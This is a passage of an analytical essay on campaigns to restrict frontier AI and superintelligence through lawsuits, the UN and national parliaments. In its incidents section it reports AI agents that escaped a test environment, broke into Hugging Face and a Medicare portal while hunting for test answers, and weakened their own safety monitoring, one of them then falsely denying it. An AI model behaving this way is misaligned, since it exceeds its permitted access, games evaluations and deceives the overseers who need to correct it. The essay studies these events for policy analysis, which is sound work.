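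American campaigners have turned to the courts instead. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. They are asking a judge to bar the companies from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) rests on a California statute against unlawful and unfair business practices. The lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, and the legal team includes Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology.

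The plaintiffs describe five practices as unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny:

- recursive self-improvement of AI systems
- development of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deployment of advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deployment of systems that hack other people's computers
- deployment of systems that can escape their developers' control

The suit therefore combines demands that the international campaigns keep separate. An order against self-improvement or hacking would be a specific red line, while an order against developing superintelligence would be a ban, though only for the companies named. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the case in a headline that mentioned bioweapons and cyberattacks but not superintelligence, presumably because the public finds weapons easier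 to picture.

Future harm is a difficult basis for a lawsuit, as it is for a campaign. A private plaintiff under this statute must have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats. They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Public nuisance law covers harm to public health and can apply to harm that has not yet happened. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

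The plaintiffs will probably not get their freeze. Judges seldom stop an entire industry, this one would have to rely mainly on predictions, and the order would not apply to developers in China. But if the case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents under American law. Lawsuits against tobacco companies in the 1990s produced millions of pages that researchers still use. Such documents might matter more to the campaign than the verdict, because the companies it targets hold most of the data.

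State governments have stronger claims and more resources. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 and asked the judge in September to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. In October eight more states sued, seeking to bar the company from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

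If Florida did extract OpenAI's pause, it is the most substantial concession anyone has won from a frontier company. The timing fits, and a company awaiting a hearing has good reason to look careful. However, the UN panel's brief, a public promise by OpenAI's rivals to slow down, and revelations about OpenAI's agents all came in the same weeks, and any of them could have persuaded the company to stop. OpenAI also decides for itself when the new safeguards are good enough.

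Lawsuits can also work against restraint. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Claims Journal's *Lawsuit* (2026) reports that four paying subscribers filed an antitrust suit within a week. They argue that companies may slow down individually but may not agree to do so, because an agreement gives customers less for their money. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption.

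Amodei's essay also offers some evidence of moral leverage. In July, senior employees of several leading laboratories had signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asking governments to support a global slowdown. Executives depend on those employees and presumably don't want to be known for ignoring them. Moral pressure has had no comparable effect on President Trump, who rejected the companies' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". Evans and Rodríguez-Garavito observed in 2018 that nationalist leaders attack advocacy networks to discredit them, and a leader whose supporters enjoy such attacks may gain from foreign disapproval. Votes may provide more leverage in Washington, since the Democrats who won back Congress in November have stressed the need to regulate AI.

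### Accountability politics

Once a government has promised something in public, activists can compare its conduct with the promise. In the Helsinki Accords of 1975, the Soviet Union accepted a list of human rights in exchange for recognition of Europe's post-war borders. Soviet leaders considered the human rights clauses harmless. Dissidents in Moscow then formed a group to monitor compliance, and sympathisers in New York founded Helsinki Watch, which became Human Rights Watch. For years the Soviet government had to answer complaints based on a text it had signed.

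The closest parallel to Helsinki for frontier AI is a set of pledges made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the companies adequately reduced them. They pledged not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below those thresholds. They also promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Most of the best-known American developers did so, roughly on time.

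This is nominally a commitment to red lines, but, as the organisers of the Global Call point out, nothing prevents a company from setting its thresholds too high or setting none. Each AI company writes the standard by which it asks to be judged, whereas the Moscow dissidents could quote a text that 35 states had negotiated. Barkett and colleagues compare the companies' arrangement with the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for that certification on behalf of the American regulator.

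Some of the companies' promises are nevertheless precise enough to hold them to. The Global Call's organisers quote OpenAI's rule that it will "halt further development" of a model with critical hacking abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. The required action is clear, but outsiders cannot establish that a model has reached the critical level, because OpenAI defines the level, runs the tests and decides what to publish about them. Accountability politics depends on checking whether promises are kept, and the Seoul pledges provide no way to do that.

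Public scorecards are meant to fill this gap. The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index, in which outside reviewers grade the leading companies on matters such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. In the summer 2025 edition, no company scored above C+ overall or above D for its plans to keep superhuman AI under control. The institute published another edition in summer 2026. Grades make policy documents easy to compare and are short enough for journalists to use in headlines.

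Such an index can measure only what companies disclose, so a developer might raise its grade by publishing a better document. Barkett and colleagues warn that organisations can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster, as NASA did before it lost the space shuttle *Challenger*. The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so a company with a poor grade can dismiss the institute as an opponent. And because the index ranks companies against one another, a company with mediocre results can still boast of coming first.

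Other activists focus on contradictions between what companies say and what they do. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies warned of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter* accused them of fighting the safeguards that would help. The November complaint takes this approach further by quoting Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors, in its stock market filing, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

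In these statements, executives predict a disaster but don't promise to prevent it, whereas the Helsinki Accords contained promises. The plaintiffs use the quotations to prove that the companies know about the danger. That is a sensible legal argument, but if candid warnings become evidence in lawsuits, lawyers may advise future executives to stop giving them, and the public would lose one of its few sources of information about the danger.

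### Five levels of influence

Keck and Sikkink distinguish five levels of influence to separate winning attention from changing behaviour, which is harder. A network may first create an issue and put it on the agenda. It may then change what states and international organisations say, the procedures of institutions, the policies of its targets, and finally how states behave. Keck and Sikkink treat these levels as rough stages because once a government has changed its language, activists can hold it to what it said. The table extends the fifth level to companies because they build frontier AI.

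| Tactic | Most advanced result so far | Level | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The UN Secretary-General uses the scientific panel's findings to press governments to act | 2: what states and organisations say | Most governments drew no conclusion about prohibitions |
| Symbolic | Senior UN officials use the term "red lines" | 2: what states and organisations say | States have not agreed on any line |
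| Leverage | OpenAI paused training its most capable models after Florida's court filing | 5: behaviour | Other pressures came at the same time, and the pause was voluntary |
| Accountability | Companies published safety frameworks after pledging to do so in Seoul | 4: policy | Governments arranged the pledge, and companies set their own thresholds |

The creation of the UN panel is a change at the third level, in institutional procedures. Scientists who had warned about AI for years deserve some of the credit, but so do governments that wanted a source of expertise outside the United States and China. The campaign against autonomous weapons also reached this level by helping to bring about the Geneva talks.

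For a ban on superintelligence, the evidence hardly goes beyond the first level. The campaigns have got legislators and newspapers to discuss a ban, and the November lawsuit has put the subject before a judge. The results at higher levels all concern managing AI or a pause that a company can end when it likes. Florida's motion against OpenAI, still pending in mid-November, could change that slightly. If the judge grants it, a frontier company will for the first time need an outsider's consent to build its next model, and a state attorney general, who has the power to compel an answer, will have obtained the order.

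## Incidents and moral shocks as triggers

Florida's lawyers and the company's own accidents each gave OpenAI a reason to pause in September. Campaigners often hope that a bad enough accident will win them the prohibitions that petitions have not. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, ControlAI founder Miotti (2026) urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". By then, AI agents had already broken into the systems of at least two organisations. Sociologists and political scientists have long asked whether such events lead to rules, and they have three separate ideas about it.

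### How an event can change politics

The sociologist James Jasper coined the term moral shock for an event or piece of information that outrages people enough to make them act. Goodwin and Jasper (2006), in *Emotions and Social Movements*, stress that a moral shock can recruit someone "whether or not the person has acquaintances in the movement". Other sociologists had explained recruitment mainly by personal contacts. One of Goodwin and Jasper's examples is the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* decision, which angered some American women, mainly Catholic housewives, into lives of anti-abortion activism. They add that a sudden threat can arouse both dread and anger, and dread may paralyse people while anger gets them to organise. This is a problem for campaigns about human extinction, because the subject produces dread much more readily than anger.

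A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm or near miss that pushes an issue up the political agenda, whether or not it recruits anyone. The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term in his work on the US Congress, and Thomas Birkland later narrowed it. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) counts an event as potentially focusing if it is rare and harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. He looks for its effects over the following two years. He says "potentially" because nobody can tell until afterwards how much attention an event has drawn.

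Kingdon's policy window is the short period in which attention to a problem can lead to legislation. He thought that problems, proposals and political moods mostly develop separately. A window opens when advocates can attach a proposal they already have to a problem that people have just noticed, while politicians are receptive. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act well before the official commission began its work. The political right had wanted many of the act's provisions for years.

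| Idea | What should follow an incident | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Moral shock | Outraged strangers join campaigns or start new ones | Recruits come only through friends, or people are frightened and do nothing |
| Focusing event | Legislatures and international bodies spend more time on the issue | Attention stays at its earlier level for the next two years |
| Policy window | An existing proposal passes if politicians are receptive | Receptive politicians leave a ready proposal alone, or pass something nobody had prepared |

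In hindsight, it is easy to credit an incident with a change that began before it. Birkland cites research showing that the prospects of the US nuclear power industry had collapsed by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island that many people believe ended its growth. An analyst therefore has to check what was happening before the incident.

### Bans made before any use

Some campaigns want a ban before any incident has occurred. Neil Renic, who studies the regulation of war at the University of Hamburg, sorts weapons rules by timing, according to an announcement from Oxford University. States can regulate a weapon at three stages: before anyone has used it in battle, while it is new and rare, or after armies have used it widely for years. Autonomous weapons have probably reached the second stage, because armies have begun to field crude versions, while superintelligence is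 still at the first.

Campaigners who seek a ban before a weapon is in use have no victims to show. In 1899, for example, the American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan opposed a ban on gas shells because, he argued, nobody could yet prove them inhumane. But early campaigners also face fewer generals and manufacturers who depend on the weapon.

Sweden and Switzerland began pressing for the ban on blinding lasers in 1986. The campaign had no victims to point to, so in 1994 the Red Cross published a pamphlet comparing the lasers to the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. Early in 1995, two laser weapons that could be used against people were advertised for sale, and officials who had thought the problem remote began to take it more seriously. The US Defense Department dropped its research programme, and states adopted the ban that autumn.

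In 1868 Russia proposed a ban on explosive bullets, which had been designed to destroy ammunition wagons but caused terrible wounds in people. Nineteen states agreed. The ban covered only wars between the parties, so Britain remained free to use the bullets in its colonies. But it made the next ban easier. When Britain began producing bullets that expanded inside the body, other governments argued that these violated the spirit of the 1868 agreement and prohibited them in 1899. Britain accepted the ban by 1907.

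The effort to ban bombing from the air was much less successful. In 1899 several powers agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. By 1907 France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed renewing the ban. Britain, which had refused to ratify the first ban, now supported one because it feared for its naval supremacy. An Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane in 1911, and by the end of the First World War all the main belligerents had bombed enemy cities. Later diplomats and judges built on the early rules, but states did not formally agree on rules for air attacks until 1977.

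Much of the difference comes from how useful the weapons seemed. Few armies wanted blinding lasers, whereas several expected bombers to win wars. Britain's change of mind also shows that a government may support a ban out of self-interest, because it expects to lose the race. By this reasoning, countries that expect to fall behind are the most likely to support a ban on superintelligence, and the leading country is the least likely.

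The usual case for acting early, before interests become entrenched, is also weaker for superintelligence than it was for lasers. Nobody has built a superintelligence, but a very large industry already hopes to, and investors have already funded the effort. A failed rule can serve as the foundation for a better one, but the rules on bombing took 78 years to mature, with two world wars in between, and campaigners against superintelligence do not expect to get a second chance.

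### The incidents of 2026

AI campaigners no longer have to rely entirely on forecasts. While OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of an unreleased model with its usual safeguards switched off, its agent escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, explained that the agent was looking for the answers to the test. The public did not know whose agent was responsible until five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, reported OpenAI's admission.

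It later emerged that an OpenAI agent had already got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI also began to publish cases of its agents misbehaving, and Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) put the total at 19 by mid-October.

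| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | An OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal; the Australian government learns of it only in September |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits that the agent was its own |
| 21 September | The UN's scientific panel issues its brief on the breach, and Norway and Finland release the leaders' call |
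| 22 September | Guterres asks for "responsible pacing" of AI; Trump rejects international control |
| 23 September | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face brief the UN Security Council |
| 16 October | OpenAI's published cases reach 19 |
| 20 October | OpenAI describes two more cases, in which agents weakened its safety monitoring |

The breaches worked well as focusing events. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributed AI's prominence at the General Assembly to incidents in which people had lost control of the technology and to warnings from company insiders. According to Aguirre, the three executives asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. One of them, Clément Delangue, runs Hugging Face, so the Council heard from both the victim and the company responsible.

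The caution about Three Mile Island applies here too. The UN had created its scientific panel and scheduled its Geneva dialogue before anyone had heard of the Hugging Face breach, so AI would have been on the agenda in September anyway. The incidents probably explain why leaders talked about losing control of AI systems, when they might otherwise have talked mostly about access to them. The leaders' call is the clearest example of a state-signed text that cites the incidents, though it names neither company.

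The breaches injured nobody, so there is much less sign of a moral shock. The people who reacted most strongly already worked in AI or campaigned on it. Albanese's anger is closer to what Jasper meant by the term, because a foreign company's agent had entered a system that holds information about ordinary Australians.

Campaigners have tried to provoke anger themselves. Aguirre wrote that the companies' products were "escaping containment and committing crimes", and blamed Silicon Valley. This gives people somebody to be angry with, which Goodwin and Jasper consider essential. They also cite the sociologist William Gamson's warning that organisers looking for a concrete target tend to exaggerate the role of individuals and overlook structural causes. If companies cut corners because they are competing with one another, punishing OpenAI alone would leave most of the problem in place.

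The policy window is the most informative of the three tests, because proposals for testing and oversight and proposals for prohibitions were both ready. Companies had promised in Seoul to test their models, and the Global Call had suggested an international inspectorate. The scientists' statement of March 2024 had drawn a red line at AI systems that carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own, which is close to what happened in July. Even if the damage in July was not serious enough to cross that line, the leaders could have endorsed it for the future, but they asked only for testing and oversight.

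A ready proposal was therefore not enough. Birkland found something similar after the shootings at Columbine High School in 1999. Americans blamed guns, video games, lax parents and underfunded schools, but Congress passed tougher penalties and more money for school security because it could enact those measures. Testing had the same advantage in September, since a leader could ask for it without shutting down any company.

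### The school in Minab

The incident with the most victims was a strike in the Iran war that killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to help officers select targets, helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says nothing shows its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had published no findings by late November.

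In September, Aguirre asked "how many people have to get hurt before governments step up". Minab suggests that no number of injured people is enough by itself, since the parties to the Geneva weapons convention could not agree in November to negotiate a binding rule.

The September call is not binding, and negotiations on autonomous weapons also gained plenty of nonbinding support in 2026, so it would be hasty to conclude that governments acted after a software company was hacked but ignored the deaths of children. Much of the new support for negotiating came at the expert group's session in March, just after the war began. The timing suggests a link, but the African Group had probably been preparing its joint statement since before the war.

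A more important difficulty is that the expert group's draft treaty excludes attacks whose target and timing a person has chosen. Maven reportedly ran on Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). If an officer approved the strike on the school, even the most ambitious treaty on autonomous weapons might not have applied to it. Campaigners therefore could not easily argue that the treaty would have prevented the strike.

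Campaigners could have used Minab to argue for a wider rule, covering software that recommends targets as well as weapons that select them. Doing so would have reopened a definition that took the expert group years to agree on, weeks before the conference where campaigners hoped to start negotiations. It would also have made the United States more hostile.

### What turns a shock into a rule

Victims matter more when the audience feels connected to them. Goodwin and Jasper describe American churchgoers who learned in the early 1980s of their government's covert role in Central America. Those who had met missionaries and refugees from the region were especially likely to become activists, on behalf of people they felt they knew. Few voters in the countries that make AI systems know anyone in Minab. In *Resonance of Moral Shocks in Abolitionist Animal Rights Advocacy*, Wrenn (2013) questions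 how reliably images of suffering recruit people and ties their success to what the audience already believes.

An incident is more likely to turn sympathy into a demand for rules when its cause is clear. Once OpenAI had admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, nobody could deny that an AI agent had carried it out. At Minab, the evidence is classified, the supplier disputes it, and several human errors may have contributed, so a government under criticism can promise to update its maps instead of restricting AI. This difference favours rules on frontier AI over rules on weapons, at least while companies keep publishing their accidents and armies do not.

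Even a well-documented event can lead people to different remedies. The facts of the Hugging Face breach fit four different lessons. The UN panel's default reading was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. Willison thought the breach made the strongest case yet that unequal access to advanced models was hurting efforts to secure software, which is a reason to make the models more widely available. Aguirre wanted a halt to self-improving AI. An official in Washington could just as reasonably decide that the United States must speed up development to have an agent this good at hacking before China does.

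The company at fault can also present an accident as reassuring. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry told Congress that the plant's backup systems had worked, and pointed out that the accident had done no visible damage. OpenAI titled its July admission "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which a hurried reader might have taken for the announcement of a collaboration.

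Birkland notes that opponents of change try to delay it until the alarm has passed and people start to think about costs. By his two-year measure, the effects of Minab should fade by early 2028 and those of the Hugging Face breach by that July. The expert group on autonomous weapons will report to the 2028 annual meeting, which would normally take place in November. Unless something else happens first, states will decide after both incidents have lost most of their force.

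*Moral Shocks and (De) mobilization*, a study of the Palestinian liberation movement, points out that researchers know more about how shocks start protests than about what happens afterward. This gap makes it hard to justify any confident prediction about the next AI incident, including the common one that a large enough disaster would produce a ban. A disaster might equally convince each great power that it cannot trust the others to stop.

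### Whether small incidents dull the alarm

A series of small accidents could make the public less ready for strict rules, although many people expect the reverse. Barkett and colleagues apply the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation breaks a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and the breach gradually becomes routine. Before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA's engineers had repeatedly found damage to the seals on the shuttle's booster rockets, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. By the night before the fatal launch, the engineers who wanted to delay had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when their managers should have had to prove it was safe.

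Barkett and colleagues write about organisations, but the same thing could happen to the public. The first report of an AI agent breaking into another company made news around the world, but the nineteenth case on OpenAI's list did not. Birkland defines focusing events as rare, and incidents of agents misbehaving no longer are. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* raises a related concern about the COVID-19 pandemic, an enormous event that came with a flood of information, misinformation and political polarisation. People who constantly hear about a danger from sources they distrust may stop listening.

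Kingdon thought, however, that officials could dismiss one accident as a fluke but would start to see a pattern if another followed soon after. The American transport specialists he interviewed brought up air crashes only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago had happened within a year of each other. The leaders' call in September fits Kingdon's account better than it fits numbing, because its signatories referred to several kinds of failure rather than a single incident at OpenAI.

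Both effects are plausible, and they may work at different speeds. Incidents a few weeks apart look like a trend, but people stop noticing them when they happen every week for two years. Severity also matters, because people would find it hard to get used to incidents that keep getting worse. A long series of harmless ones, however, could lead people to conclude that losing control of an AI agent is survivable. That would be a poor inference about more capable systems, as it was about the shuttle.

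Aviation suggests that frequent reports need not dull anyone's judgement. American pilots can report small mistakes anonymously and without blame, and after a crash an independent board investigates and publishes all its findings. Barkett and colleagues recommend both for AI. The main difference is that in aviation somebody has a duty to explain each failure, whether or not newspapers are still covering it, while OpenAI decides for itself which cases to publish and how thoroughly to investigate them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company said in October it had no satisfying explanation for why two of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety checks. One of them had then falsely denied doing so.

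## The boomerang pattern when the targets are great powers

Activists who want a ban on superintelligence need governments to impose one, but the two that matter most, the United States and China, do not support it. Keck and Sikkink's boomerang pattern describes what activists can do when their own government will not listen. They take their evidence to allies abroad, usually international NGOs. Those allies persuade a foreign government or an international body to press the activists' government, which then gives way, at least in part.

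The rubber tappers of Acre, in the Brazilian Amazon, are a classic case of the boomerang pattern. In the 1980s they were losing their forest to cattle ranchers, and a new road would have brought more ranchers. Their leader, Chico Mendes, got nowhere with the Brazilian government. In 1987 American environmentalists brought him to the United States to meet officials of the Inter-American Development Bank, which was lending Brazil money for the road, and politicians in Washington, who helped to fund the bank. The bank suspended its payments until Brazil did more to protect the forest and its inhabitants. Brazil later created large reserves for the tappers. Mendes's foreign allies could influence the national government but could not protect him in Acre, where a rancher's son murdered him in December 1988.

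Keck and Sikkink thought this kind of pressure worked only on a vulnerable target. Some governments are open to material incentives, as Brazil was because it wanted the loan. Others care about their reputation, especially if they have broken public promises or want acceptance from a group of states they admire. A government that needs little from outsiders and does not mind their disapproval can ignore them.

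Scholars often assumed that the blocked group would be in a poor country and its helpers in a rich one. E-IR's *From Transnational to Transcalar* introduces a 2022 book, edited by the political scientists Christopher Pallas and Elizabeth Bloodgood, that rejects this assumption. In one of the book's cases, Mayan beekeepers joined local businesses and used the Mexican courts against a multinational company. On this view, activists choose their target, their partners and the level at which they work, and many never need a foreign ally.

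### Washington and Beijing as targets

American campaigners can publish, sue and testify, and some members of Congress agree with them. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and that some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff.

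The campaigners face opponents with more votes and more money. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Leading the Future, a group of political action committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and technology executives to support candidates who favour light regulation. The Democrats' victory in November makes regulation more likely, but a Democratic majority that wants AI companies to test their models may not want to ban superintelligence, and President Trump can veto any bill it passes.

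In China the obstacle comes much earlier. Since 2017, foreign NGOs have had to register with the police and find an official sponsor before they can work there, and a Chinese scientist who publicly asked Washington to pressure Beijing would take a serious personal risk. According to E-IR, Chinese climate groups that wanted to influence global agreements instead worked in partnership with their own government. The Chinese scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety did something similar when their group took its red lines to senior officials in 2024. This approach doesn't need foreign pressure, but a proposal can advance only as far as officials want to take it.

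American campaigners can easily find allies abroad, but they will struggle to find one with as much leverage over the United States or China as the World Bank had over Brazil. Governments that might try to shame the United States also depend on it. Canada sells most of its exports there, and most European countries rely on American forces for their defence.

### The American refusal at the UN

The General Assembly's debate in September showed how Washington responds to such requests. Secretary-General Guterres opened it on 22 September by asking the countries that lead in AI to share information about emerging safety risks. Less than an hour later, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" and said that his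 Justice Department would watch AI closely. He also wanted the world to call the technology "super intelligence", but according to Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026), the leaders who spoke after him kept saying "artificial".

The heads of two American AI companies took the opposite side the next day. France had convened a Security Council meeting, where Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the members. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported that Altman told them "we could lose control of the future to AI". He and Amodei both asked governments to set safeguards and to keep AI power from concentrating in one company or country. Amodei wanted an agreement that AI must not build biological weapons, a way to verify what models can do, and common standards for testing. The first is a specific red line,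 while the others belong with the demand for human control. Neither man is reported to have asked for a ban on superintelligence.

Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, contrasted the president's speech with the executives' request. In a way, the executives were attempting a boomerang of their own, since they went to an international body for rules that their government had refused. They are an odd fit for the role of the blocked group, because they run the laboratories and could slow down without anyone's permission, although competition and antitrust law make it hard for them to do so together. The government that had refused them also holds a veto in the body they appealed to.

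Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded in the same room that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build new global institutions. He instead offered America's allies a share in the benefits. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and urged countries to promote open-source models, which is China's own approach. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not ignore the executives "because they are right", and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency.

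### Two chances to block a norm

Trump and Kratsios used different arguments, which affects what campaigners should do next. Alan Bloomfield's *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* (2015) uses the term "norm antipreneurs" for actors who defend an established norm against a proposed one. Researchers had written much about norm entrepreneurs but little about the people who stop them, partly because they mostly studied successful campaigns.

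A norm entrepreneur has to show that the present arrangement is causing a moral problem and then offer a workable replacement. An antipreneur can win by defeating either argument. The simplest way to deny the problem is to call the other side alarmist, as Trump did when he claimed that the people now warning about AI were "the very same people" who had predicted disaster from global warming. This charge is harder to sustain when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI give the same warning about their own products. Kratsios instead rejected the remedy without disputing the worries.

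Opponents of the Sanders bill also attack the remedy. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, by its sponsors' own account. This is a fair objection to a law that carries prison sentences. "Human cognitive ability" could mean the ability to do one thing or everything, so a judge would have to decide which.

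Bloomfield also draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, who found that people tend to keep an old idea even after it fails, unless a credible alternative already has some support. People have put money into the old arrangement and are used to it, while the new one is untried. International institutions add to this advantage, because most can act only with states' consent, a consensus or a large majority. The Security Council can bind every state on matters of peace and security, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

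Opponents of a new norm or institution often need only to delay it. In 2007 the UN secretary-general asked for a special adviser on the responsibility to protect, the principle that states should act to prevent mass atrocities. Opponents resisted in the UN's budget committee, and he did not get the full arrangement until 2010. An international AI institution of the kind that leaders proposed in September would also need money and staff, so opponents who lost the vote to create it could fight it again over its budget.

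The concept fits AI less well than it fits sovereignty or the old laws of war. Bloomfield thinks it is most useful when treaties or very long practice have entrenched the existing norm, and no treaty gives companies a right to build superintelligence. They have only the presumption that they may build what no law forbids. The political scientist Clifford Bob, whose work Bloomfield discusses, sees such disputes as wars between rival campaigns that use much the same tactics, including trying to destroy each other's frames. Trump's attempt to rename the technology looks like an example of this tactic. If "super intelligence" becomes an ordinary word for the chatbot on everyone's phone, a demand to ban it will sound absurd.

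### ControlAI and the inverse boomerang

Campaigners who cannot get past the great powers at the UN can still go to national parliaments. *Inverting the Boomerang* (Pallas, 2017) describes this route. International NGOs that are blocked at the global level start a campaign themselves and recruit local activists to help. Pressure runs from the international level down to the local level and back up, the reverse of what happened in Acre.

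The best example in AI is ControlAI, which tries to persuade lawmakers in one country after another to get their governments to pursue a worldwide prohibition. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. Its *2025 Impact report* sets out a plan to work in every G7 country.

ControlAI's campaign has gone furthest in Britain. The fullest account of its recruitment there is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a colleague from a volunteer community that collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declare. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament in December 2024. By 5 May 2026, about three staff members had held more than 160 meetings and signed up 125 politicians, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Among the politicians they met who did not already support the campaign,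 about half signed up.

| Campaign | Demand | Supporters | Time taken | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 politicians, 93 at Westminster | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour (2020) | Climate and nature law | 246 MPs and peers | About 5.5 years | 1 to 2 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | Referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3 to 5 |
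| The Big Ask (2005) | Binding climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10 to 20 |

At Westminster, ControlAI gained about 70 supporters a year and Zero Hour about 45. ControlAI's pace is quick for an issue that few politicians had heard of. But the number and speed of signatures are poor guides to whether a law will follow. The Big Ask's MPs signed a motion, which commits them to very little, and the campaign still got its Climate Change Act in 2008.

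The 125 also endorsed a call for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" rather than a ban, even though, according to the same statement, superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". On that wording, they belong with those who demand human control, although ControlAI presents them as supporters of a campaign for prohibition.

Some have since gone further. On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a House of Lords debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). One speaker recalled that the Warnock committee had proposed its 14-day limit on embryo research well before scientists could keep embryos alive that long, and that the limit helped to set a global standard. In March, eleven MPs sponsored an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency.

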